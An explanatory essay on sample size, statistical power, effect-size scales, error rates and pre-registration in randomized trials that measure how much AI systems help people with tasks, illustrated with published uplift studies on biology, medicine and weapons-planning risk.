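# Sample size calculation and pre-registration in studies of AI uplift

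## What an uplift study measures and how chance can mislead it

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give one group the system and another group a specified alternative, most often ordinary internet search, and set both groups the same task. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. The task can be fixing software, diagnosing an illness or carrying out laboratory procedures, as novices did in the trial by the research organization Active Site. Despite the name, uplift can be zero or negative, and people sometimes do worse with an AI system than without it.

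Uplift studies usually use a design from medicine, the two-arm randomized trial. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups, or arms. One arm works with the AI system, and the other, the control arm, works without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't in skill, motivation and experience with chatbots. Randomization balances these traits on average, along with traits that nobody thought to measure. If the arms' results differ at the end of a well-run trial, the cause is either the AI system or chance, and much of the statistics in an uplift study is used to distinguish between the two.

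The size of the uplift depends heavily on what the control arm has instead of the model being tested. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from an independent evaluation organization, had no arm without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of machine learning code run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's newer model Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5 they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the uplift of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. The pilot did not measure the uplift of either model over working without AI, which could be far larger.

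### Why benchmark scores do not settle the matter

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a model answers by itself. Developers can run one on every new model at little cost, unlike a trial, which has to recruit new people each time. But a benchmark leaves out the user and the alternative to the model, both of which uplift depends on.

A model can perform much better alone than people do when they use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide how urgently to seek care. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control arm, free to use whatever they would use at home, did significantly better. Users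 often left out symptoms, and when a model did suggest the right condition, they didn't reliably adopt it. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and the percentages would probably differ today. Still, the problem could not be seen from exam-style benchmarks, since in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%.

Benchmarks do not always overstate the help people get. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that, on computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity, novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. There too, the models alone often beat the people using them. Users in both studies lost part of what the models could do, but uplift was negative in one study and large in the other,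 and nobody could have predicted which from the models' own scores.

Red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful output from a model, has a similar gap. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such exercises stop once harmful content appears and rarely check what the same person could have done with a web search.

### Who relies on the results

AI developers and governments use uplift studies to judge whether a model is safe to release. Some developers have written uplift into their safety policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) defines a critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when the uplift it gives to actors with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", relative to a baseline without generative AI. Google may then release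 the model to outside users only after an internal governance body reviews a written safety case and accepts the remaining risk. The definition doesn't include a numerical threshold for uplift, so researchers designing a trial to inform that decision have to choose one.

Amazon has already acted on a trial of this kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans in the same four weapon domains, some with a pre-release model and some with public tools only. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The team had decided in advance what would count as material uplift, including a minimum gain on the rating scales, and only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then changed the model's training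 and its content moderation before wider deployment, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. One limitation, which is hard to avoid, is that the grades are experts' predictions about plans that nobody carried out.

Because decisions like these depend on a study's result, missing a real effect can lead to the public release of a dangerous model, and finding an effect that doesn't exist can hold back a harmless product.

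### A trial with forty people

Suppose a team recruits 40 novices and randomly assigns 20 to attempt a task with an AI system (the AI arm) and 20 to attempt it with internet search alone (the control arm). Three people in the control arm complete the task, and six in the AI arm do. The base rate, which is the share of the control arm that succeeds, is 15%, and the success rate with AI is 30%. The risk difference is 15 percentage points. The risk ratio is 2, so the AI system appears to have doubled people's chances of success.

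Suppose instead that the AI system has no effect, so the same nine people would have succeeded in either arm. Random assignment alone would then put at least six of the nine in one arm or the other 45% of the time, according to a standard calculation called Fisher's exact test. That figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the system has no effect. A p-value of 0.45 means that chance could easily have produced the gap. It is often misread as a 45% probability that the system has no effect.

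A confidence interval is usually more informative, because it gives a range for the size of the effect. The simplest 95% confidence interval for a difference between two success rates is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20), or about 0.13, so the interval runs from roughly −10 to +40 percentage points. (If the team repeated the whole trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.) The data are compatible with an AI system that somewhat lowers the success rate and with one that nearly quadruples it, so it would be a serious mistake to report this trial as evidence that the model is safe.

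Real trials have produced results not much more informative than this. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND study that assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). With so few teams, this result is consistent with the model being either useless or fairly helpful.

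Before a trial, researchers choose a significance level, or alpha, conventionally 0.05, and they declare an effect if the p-value is at or below it. If there is no effect, declaring one is a false positive, and with an alpha of 0.05 the chance of this is at most 5%. A false negative is a failure to detect an effect that exists. Power is the probability that the trial will detect an effect of a stated size, and so avoid a false negative. The size must be stated because the same trial can have excellent power to detect a tenfold improvement and almost none to detect a doubling.

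### How often the small trial misses a doubling

Now suppose the doubling is real, so that the true success rate is 15% without the AI system and 30% with it. Each row of the table gives a possible number of successes in the control arm and the number the AI arm would then need for the 40-person trial to reach significance at the 0.05 level under Fisher's test.

| Control successes (of 20) | Probability of that number | AI successes needed (of 20) | Probability of reaching them | Both together |
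|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 5 | 76.2% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 7 | 39.2% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 9 | 11.3% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 10 | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 11 | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Higher control counts add almost nothing to the total, so the last column sums to the trial's power, which is about 12%, and so the trial would miss a real doubling about seven times out of eight.

The power is low partly because Fisher's test is conservative when counts are small. If both true rates were 15%, it would give a false positive only about 2% of the time, well below the permitted 5%. The ordinary chi-squared test has a false positive rate close to 5% and raises the power to about 20%, but the study would still miss the effect about four times in five.

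### Why the significant results exaggerate

The table also shows why every significant result in the AI system's favor overstates its effect in this trial. Such a result requires at least five more successes in the AI arm than in the control arm, which is a difference of 25 percentage points with 20 people per arm. The true difference is 15 points, so an accurate estimate can never be significant. The average estimate among significant results in the AI system's favor is about 36 points, some 2.4 times the true difference.

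If a hundred teams ran this same trial, about 88 would find no significant effect and might not publish. The other 12 would publish papers that largely agree, reporting that the AI system raises success by roughly 36 points. Those papers would overstate the true effect by more than a factor of two, even though nobody had cheated or made an arithmetical error. Finding an effect is therefore a weaker defense of a small study than it sounds.

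The same pattern appears in the social and behavioral sciences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) cites evidence that replications in these fields typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. Small samples are unlikely to be the only reason, since selective analysis also inflates reported effects.

### Two safeguards, and the errors they leave alone

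The remedy for misses and imprecision is enough participants. Keep the same success rates but put 200 people in each arm, so that 30 succeed without the AI system and 60 with it. The confidence interval shrinks to between 7 and 23 percentage points. Such a trial would detect the doubling about 95% of the time, and since a gap of around 8 points is now enough for significance, accurate estimates pass and most of the exaggeration disappears. (How to find the right number for a given base rate and effect is a calculation in its own right.)

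Adding participants does not, however, lower the false positive rate, which stays at the alpha the team chose as long as the team runs only the test it planned. If analysts can choose the outcome, subgroup or test after seeing the data, they have many chances to get a p-value below 0.05, whatever the size of the trial. Pre-registration limits these chances by having researchers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, design and analysis before they know the results.

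Neither an adequate sample size nor pre-registration corrects a biased design. If a third of the control arm secretly uses a chatbot at home and matches the AI arm's 30% success rate, the control success rate rises from 15% to 20%, and the apparent uplift falls from 15 points to 10. Recruiting ten times as many people would only narrow the confidence interval around 10 points, and a pre-registered analysis would give the same wrong estimate.

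Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners. One pointed out that anyone in an internet-only arm can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get a drug that the researchers withhold. Practitioners also described models that changed without notice partway through a study. Participants always know whether they have access to an AI system, so their expectations may affect how they perform. The choice of task matters too, and Gipiškis and colleagues observe that even a sound causal estimate answers the wrong question if the outcome is badly chosen.

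### The studies that exist

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research institute RAND, also give the best available picture of the field. They took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 uplift studies of language models, 15 of which were randomized trials with at least two arms. Six of the 16 dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and the rest with software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine, social science and other subjects. Seven aimed, at least in part, to assess how far a model could help an attacker in the worst case.

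The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 people split evenly into two arms of 55, a study with the success rates of the invented trial would detect a doubling only about half the time. This somewhat understates the power of some real studies, which get more information from each person by measuring speed or quality instead of pass or fail, or by giving each participant several tasks. But many of the effects that matter for safety may be smaller than a doubling, or start from a base rate well under 15%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that underpowered designs dominate the literature on harmful uplift. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier studies with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

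The interviewers approached 53 experts and 16 agreed to talk, only one of them from an AI company, so the 16 studies probably underrepresent the trials that developers run in-house. Nine of the studies were already public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Those motives differ from leaving a study unpublished because its results were disappointing, but outsiders face much the same difficulty. Without a public record that the trials took place, they cannot tell whether the missing results would raise or lower the average.

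## Choosing the outcome and the smallest uplift the study must detect

Before a team can work out how many people to recruit, it has to decide what to measure and how large an improvement would matter. Both decisions depend on the policy question behind the study, which is often vague. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic's promise to identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A trial can estimate "meaningful" or "significant" help only after somebody defines it as a quantity.

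### From a policy question to an estimand

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. To define one, researchers specify the people they are studying, the conditions they are comparing, the outcome, how they will count people who drop out or break the rules, and how they will summarize the difference between conditions. This scheme comes from guidance for drug trials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used it for the Active Site trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

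That trial addressed the policy concern that language models might teach novices the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The researchers recruited adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory, with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The main estimand was the difference between the arms in the share of people who succeeded at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

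Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept them in their assigned arms and counted them as non-completers. It therefore estimated the effect of giving people access to the models, whether or not they persisted. A supporting analysis covered only the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions. These participants may seem more like a determined attacker, but if the AI system keeps weaker participants from giving up, the people who remain in the two arms are no longer comparable.

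Different policy questions require different participants. MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a threshold based on whether the model could replace the extremely specialized expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Even a large trial with novices would provide little evidence about whether a model crosses this threshold.

### Which outcome to make primary

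The primary outcome is the one measurement on which the study's main conclusion rests. The main candidates are success on a whole chain of tasks, success on a single step, a graded score, and the time taken. They differ in how relevant they are to the decision and in how much information they provide per participant.

If causing harm requires every step, success on the whole chain is the most relevant. Its weakness is that few people may finish. Suppose a chain has three tasks, everyone attempts all three, and on each task 30% succeed without AI and 40% with it. If success on one task is independent of success on the others, 2.7% complete the whole chain without AI and 6.4% with it. The number of participants a study needs is roughly proportional to the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the difference between the arms. By that measure, a study that counts how many tasks each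 person completes needs about a quarter as many people as a study of whole-chain success, and a study of one task alone needs about 70% as many. (The savings are usually smaller in practice, because people who do well at one task tend to do well at the others.)

Outcomes that need fewer participants can mislead, though. If an AI system helps a great deal with two easy tasks but not with the hard one that stops nearly everyone, the number of tasks completed rises but the number of people who could make a virus does not. Results on single steps and whole chains can differ greatly. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models outscored experts on several sets of biology problems, while in the Active Site laboratory study the models did not raise completion of the core tasks. The studies also differ in other ways, above all in whether participants had to handle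 cells and pipettes, so the choice of outcome explains only part of the contrast.

Graded scores capture partial progress, but their relevance depends on the rubric. In a trial that Anthropic described in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% with basic internet resources and 63% with Claude Opus 4, yet every participant's plan contained critical failures. If the outcome had been the share of plans without critical failures, it would have been zero in every group. I would not call either outcome wrong, but the average scores suggest a large uplift and the share of plans without critical failures would have shown none.

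A related problem is that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing, as Gipiškis and colleagues warn in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The risk is particularly high when graders score written plans.

Completion time is a natural outcome when nearly everyone finishes and the benefit of the AI system is speed, as in much software work. When few people finish, a comparison of finishers' times covers only two small and unusual groups. Hong and colleagues avoided this by including participants who did not finish in the time analysis. They still treated the times only as a rough sign of efficiency, because people worked on several tasks in parallel.

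For decisions about catastrophic misuse, whole-chain success is usually the best primary outcome if enough of the control arm can achieve it. If almost nobody can, the team can allow more time or supply some of the difficult parts, though this makes the study somewhat less realistic. Partial progress works well as a secondary outcome. The Active Site team pre-registered a milestone for each task, such as keeping cells alive through one round of growth instead of three. These milestones came too late in the procedures to separate people who had made a good start from people who had barely begun. The researchers later tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI arm was ahead on 21 of them.

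### One effect on four scales

An AI system might raise the share of people who complete one task from 5% to 10%, and the share who complete an easier task from 40% to 45%.

| Scale | Calculation | 5% to 10% | 40% to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | Rate with AI minus rate without | 5 points | 5 points |
| Risk ratio | Rate with AI divided by rate without | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| Odds ratio | The same division, using successes per failure | 2.11 | 1.23 |
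| Standardized difference | Risk difference divided by the outcome's standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.10 |

(For a pass-or-fail outcome with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). The table averages the two arms' variances and takes the square root.)

If a thousand people attempt either task, the AI system adds 50 successes, so the risk difference is the relevant scale when harm is proportional to the number of successes. The risk ratio may be more useful for applying a laboratory result to the outside world. The base rate is probably higher in a laboratory that supplies equipment and materials. If the real-world base rate is 0.5%, a gain of 5 percentage points is unlikely to carry over, but a doubling might.

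The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common. A rise from 40% to 80% is a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 6, so readers who mistake the odds ratio for a risk ratio can badly overestimate the effect. The standardized difference allows comparisons between scores from different rubrics, but it depends on how varied the participants are. A ten-point gain is 0.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points and 0.25 if it is 40.

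Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the uplift ratio, U, as the primary metric. It is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. They argue that it is intuitive and comparable across tasks, even when the measure is a subjective quality score. The claim about subjective scores is doubtful, because a ratio is meaningful only if zero on the scale means no performance. In Anthropic's trial, scores of 63% and 25% gave a ratio of about 2.5. If 10 of the 100 points had gone to anyone who handed in a plan, removing them would leave 53 and 15, and the ratio would be about 3.5.

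Ratios are also unstable at low base rates. Suppose the true base rate is 2%, each arm has 100 people, and six people in the AI arm succeed. The control arm will most often have one or two successes, which gives a ratio of 6 or 3. It will have three successes 18% of the time, which gives a ratio of 2, and none 13% of the time, which makes the ratio infinite. Across these outcomes, the risk difference ranges only from 3 to 6 percentage points.

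Vaccaro and colleagues interpret an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has enabled people to do something they could not do before, and they say it warrants the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if the true base rate is zero, but a control arm with no successes does not establish that. Suppose the AI system is useless, the true success rate is 5% in both arms, and each arm has 20 people. In 23% of such trials, the control arm will have no successes and the AI arm will have at least one, which would trigger the flag.

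### The smallest uplift of concern

The study must be able to detect the smallest uplift of concern, which is the smallest effect that would change the decision. Somebody has to set this number by judging how much additional harm a given uplift would cause and how much is tolerable, because it cannot be derived statistically.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to connect trial results to harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined that a repeat of the Active Site trial had found 5% success with the internet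 alone and 25% with language models. These are rough judgments about an extremely rare event, but if a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk of a catastrophe, the smallest uplift that ought to change a decision is presumably well below fivefold.

The smallest uplift of concern differs from the expected uplift, which is a guess about what the AI system will do. Teams are tempted to plan on the expected uplift when it is larger, because detecting a larger effect takes fewer participants. Suppose the smallest gain that would delay a release is 10 percentage points, but the team expects 20 and recruits enough people for 80% power to detect 20. If the true gain is 10, the power is only about 29%, and the study will probably miss an effect large enough to delay the release. A team that expects a gain of only 5 points can still plan for 10, because a 5-point gain would not delay the release.

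### Two proposed values at different base rates

Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 or more as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend planning on a standardized difference of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no benchmarks of its own. The table converts both into the success rate the AI arm would have to reach.

| Base rate | Ratio of 5 | 0.3 standard deviations | 0.4 standard deviations |
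|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 5% | 25% | 14% | 17% |
| 20% | 100% | 33% | 38% |
| 40% | Impossible | 55% | 60% |

If the base rate is 5%, a team that plans for a ratio of 5 is designing its study to detect a rise to 25%. The study could easily miss a rise to 15%, even though that would triple the number of successful novices. If the base rate is 20%, everyone in the AI arm would have to succeed to reach a ratio of 5, and above 20% no AI system could reach it.

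This ceiling affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial. In its threat analysis, Anthropic held that an uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would be acceptable. Since the control group scored 25%, the highest possible ratio was 4. If raw uplift means the difference between the scores, the 0.8 threshold was also impossible to reach, because it required a score of 105%. Although the observed ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

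The standardized values work reasonably well at moderate base rates but poorly at very low ones. At a base rate of 1%, 0.3 standard deviations is a nearly sevenfold increase, so a study sized to detect that effect would often miss even the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues had in mind. Gipiškis and colleagues offer their range as a conservative fallback and also advise researchers to fix a threshold for practical significance in advance and justify it for the domain. A safety study should set its own threshold in this way rather than use the default range. The smallest uplift of concern is clearest when stated as a pair of success rates, such as "from 5% to 12%", because anyone can calculate all four scales from it.

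### Pilots, published results and hopes

Researchers who have no threshold often take the effect from a pilot study, which can leave the main study far too small. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, give the example of a medical pilot with 100 people per arm, in which survival is 94% with a treatment and 90% without it. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 4, so the data are consistent with anything from −4 to 12 points. If the true effect is 1 point, a team that plans on 4 will need 16 times as many participants as it calculated, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

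Published estimates have the same weakness and also tend to be too high, as in the 40-person trial. If the true effect was 15 points and a team planned for 36, the average of that trial's significant estimates, it would recruit roughly a sixth of the people it needed. Pooling published studies doesn't remove the bias if they were all selected for significance.

Gelman and colleagues suggest starting from the effect that would be plausible if everything worked as intended, then reducing it because some people will benefit less or not at all. As a default for direct interventions in medicine and social science, they divide the plausible effect by four, assuming that half of people get no effect and the rest average half the plausible effect. Under this rule, a team that thinks an AI system could raise success by 20 points would expect an average gain of 5 points.

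The adjustment seems to suit uplift studies, where participants vary widely in how they use the system. In the Active Site trial, some people in the AI arm hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. But the rule only gives a realistic expected effect, so the team still has to set a threshold. That effect is also an average, which could hide a large effect on a small number of skilled and persistent users. If those users are the concern, the team should recruit people like them.

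### What forecasters predicted for the Active Site trial

Asking experts is another way to get an expected effect, and the Active Site trial provided a test. The median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 12% of the internet-only arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. (The team's own planning assumptions, about 19% and 40%, were even more optimistic.)

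The forecasts came too late to influence the size of the trial, although Hong and colleagues mention them between their planning assumptions and the resulting sample size. The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and Active Site first contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August, after the participants had enrolled. Respondents made their predictions before the results were in, so the test of their accuracy is fair.

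The forecasts were clearly wrong for the AI arm but perhaps not for the internet-only control arm. With 5 successes among 76 people, the control arm's 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%, which includes the forecast of 12%. The AI arm's interval runs from about 2% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%.

Superforecasters came closest to the two success rates, with median predictions of 8% without AI and 16% with it, while the virology experts predicted 30% and 40%. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between the groups are noisy. The ranking also depends on the scale. The virologists greatly overestimated how capable novices are, but their medians imply a ratio of only 1.3, which is closer to the observed ratio of about 0.8 than the superforecasters' implied ratio of 2.

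Overestimates of this kind are common. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects. Expertise did not improve accuracy, and people who were more confident were less accurate. The average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters before using the forecasts to design an experiment. Their projects came from social science, and the right amount of shrinkage for AI uplift is unknown.

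The direction of the error may also change as models improve. After learning the Active Site results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Those predictions may turn out too low. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice. For example, they recommended the wrong DNA fragments, whereas a 2026 model recommends the right ones. An estimate of expected uplift can therefore go out of date within a year, even if the uplift that would change a decision stays the same.

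## Choosing how often the study may be wrong

Once a team has chosen an outcome and a smallest uplift of concern, it has to decide what rates of false alarms and missed dangers it can accept. The significance level sets the false alarm rate, and power determines the miss rate. With a fixed number of participants, lowering one rate raises the other.

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm, the base rate is 15%, and the team wants to detect a doubling to 30%. The team counts only a gain in the AI arm as a finding. Before the trial, it thinks the AI system is as likely to double the success rate as to have no effect. The table gives the average harm from errors at three significance levels, first if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, then the other way round. One unit is the harm from the less serious error.

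| Significance level | Chance of missing the doubling | Average cost if a miss is ten times worse | Average cost if a false alarm is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 51% | 2.58 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 18% | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 0.31 | 1.02 |

The team should use a far looser level than the usual 0.05 if misses are much worse than false alarms, and a stricter one if false alarms are much worse. The best level also depends on how likely the doubling is. If the team gave it only a 5% chance, 0.05 would be the best of the three levels even if misses were ten times as bad, because nearly every trial of this kind would have no doubling to miss and a false alarm would be the only possible error.

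Researchers in many fields use a significance level of 0.05 and 80% power. They then miss a real effect 20% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when none exists, which roughly amounts to treating a false alarm as four times as serious as a miss. A team that copies this convention in a study of biological weapons adopts the same ratio, though few people would defend it there.

### Who bears the cost of each error

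The table below covers studies of dangerous capabilities. The last column is a judgment, and people could reasonably dispute it.

| Who relies on the result | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger | Usually worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Delay, extra safeguards and a retest | Release of a model that helps attackers | Missed danger |
| Regulator | Restrictions on a harmless product | Harm to the public that restrictions could have prevented | Missed danger |
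| Researcher | A wrong finding that later studies build on | A real effect that goes unnoticed until a later study | False alarm |

The developer's row is the least clear-cut. If Amazon's radiological result was a false alarm, the retraining and retest that Gupta and colleagues describe were a modest burden. But a developer bears all of that burden immediately, while most of the harm from a miss falls on other people, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to agree to the error rates before the study starts.

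The more serious error can be different in studies of benefits. If a trial wrongly finds that an AI system helps doctors diagnose illness, hospitals may buy a useless tool. A regulator could reasonably worry more about that than about overlooking a helpful one.

### Higher power or a stricter threshold

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that studies of harmful uplift should put avoiding missed effects ahead of avoiding false alarms, reversing the usual priorities of behavioral science, because overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power at a significance level of 0.05. They take this standard from many Registered Reports, a format in which journals review a study's plan before its results exist. Existing studies fall far short of it. Among the public evaluations Vaccaro and colleagues list, those that compare separate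 groups of individuals and give group sizes had between 8 and 25 people per group.

Their numbers are more moderate than their argument. With 95% power at a significance level of 0.05, a study has a 5% chance of missing a real effect of the planned size and the same chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. Someone who believes that a miss is much worse should raise power above 95% or loosen the significance level. Loosening the level requires no extra participants, which matters when a study has room for only 50 or 100 people.

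In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Gipiškis and colleagues recommend a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, to make false positives rarer. They advise teams to plan their sample sizes at that threshold. Their main reason is that early studies set precedents in a young field, where researchers have many choices about how to analyze their data and the results affect deployment. They allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. They also want researchers to treat p-values as a continuous scale and describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or not.

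The case for 0.005 is strongest when most tested effects are not real. Suppose one in ten is real and every study has 80% power. About 36% of significant findings will then be false at a level of 0.05, but only about 5% at 0.005. If half of the tested effects are real, just 6% of significant findings are false at 0.05, so the stricter level helps much less. AI systems often help people with tasks, so uplift studies are probably closer to the second case, though the odds vary by task and model.

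More seriously, the stricter threshold protects against falsely claiming uplift, but not against falsely claiming there is none. Developers usually reassure by reporting that they found no significant uplift, and a threshold of 0.005 makes that conclusion easier to reach. In the trial with 100 people per arm, it would raise the chance of missing the doubling from 18% to 51%. Significant results would also exaggerate the effect more, because the arms would have to differ by more than the true 15 percentage points to reach significance, compared with about 10 at a threshold of 0.05.

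Vaccaro and colleagues and Gipiškis and colleagues disagree partly because the former write about harmful uplift, whereas the latter offer guidelines for trials of any AI system on any task. A strict significance threshold makes sense for a paper claiming that AI makes programmers faster. For a test that triggers further investigation before a release, I think Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument. A well-funded study can satisfy both proposals by combining 95% power with a significance threshold of 0.005. However, either proposal alone already requires roughly two-thirds more participants than the usual convention, assuming 80% power for the stricter threshold.

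### The Los Alamos pilot and the case against testing

Some researchers would rather not set error rates at all. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reached this view after running a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use ChatGPT o1 as well. Over three days, participants had to insert a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli*, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin (a precursor of insulin), and prepare a sample for testing. Each could make two attempts, and an expert offered help to anyone who was stuck.

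| Result | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Produced detectable proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first row shows a threefold difference, with a two-sided p-value of 0.52 under Fisher's exact test. With five people per arm, significance at 0.05 requires a difference of at least four successes. On the final measure, the arms differed by one. Both groups could get help from the experts, which may also have narrowed the gap.

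The team learned more from watching people work. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Volunteers also found the interface distracting and mostly used text instead. The o1 model with its research mode seemed to solve the equipment problem, but its long answers slowed people down. On the first attempt, nearly everyone got through day one. Most failures came on day two, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right density and switch on protein production.

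Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that "any notion of formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would prefer to record successes and mistakes in detail at each stage, and to give equal weight to observations of how people use the system. They add that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer.

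Variation between people is a weak argument against testing. Random assignment and significance tests exist because people vary, and greater variation requires more participants. Poor measurement is a better reason to distrust a result, but it affects descriptions as well. The claim about decisions also looks outdated, since Amazon has used a trial with a pass-or-fail rule to decide whether a model needed more safeguards before release. Such a decision can still be wrong in either direction when it is based on a rich description, and its error rates are then unknown.

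Still, describing what happened is a sensible use of a ten-person study. A p-value could not have revealed the imaginary red button, and knowing that people fail on day two helps the designers of a larger trial.

The Los Alamos team suggests that the size of the AI arm should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up would make about 100 attempts, so the team calls for at least 100 people in order to pick up successes that occur about 1% of the time. But if each participant has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 people. Choosing the size this way is in effect a power calculation, but it leaves out the control arm, which is needed to tell whether a success was due to AI.

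### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test checks for a difference between the arms in either direction. At a level of 0.05, it allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding that AI helps and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding that it harms performance. A one-sided test assigns the whole 5% to one direction, usually that AI helps, so it needs about a fifth fewer participants to detect the same improvement.

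Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test in the Active Site trial because they were asking whether language models improve novices' performance. The AI arm had one fewer success than the control arm, and the p-value was 0.759. The choice of test mattered little here, since so small a difference would not have been significant in a two-sided test either. But suppose nobody in the AI arm had succeeded and nine people in the control arm had. A two-sided Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.001, which is strong evidence that the models lowered performance. The one-sided test would give a p-value of 1, and the team could not have claimed harm without switching tests after seeing the data.

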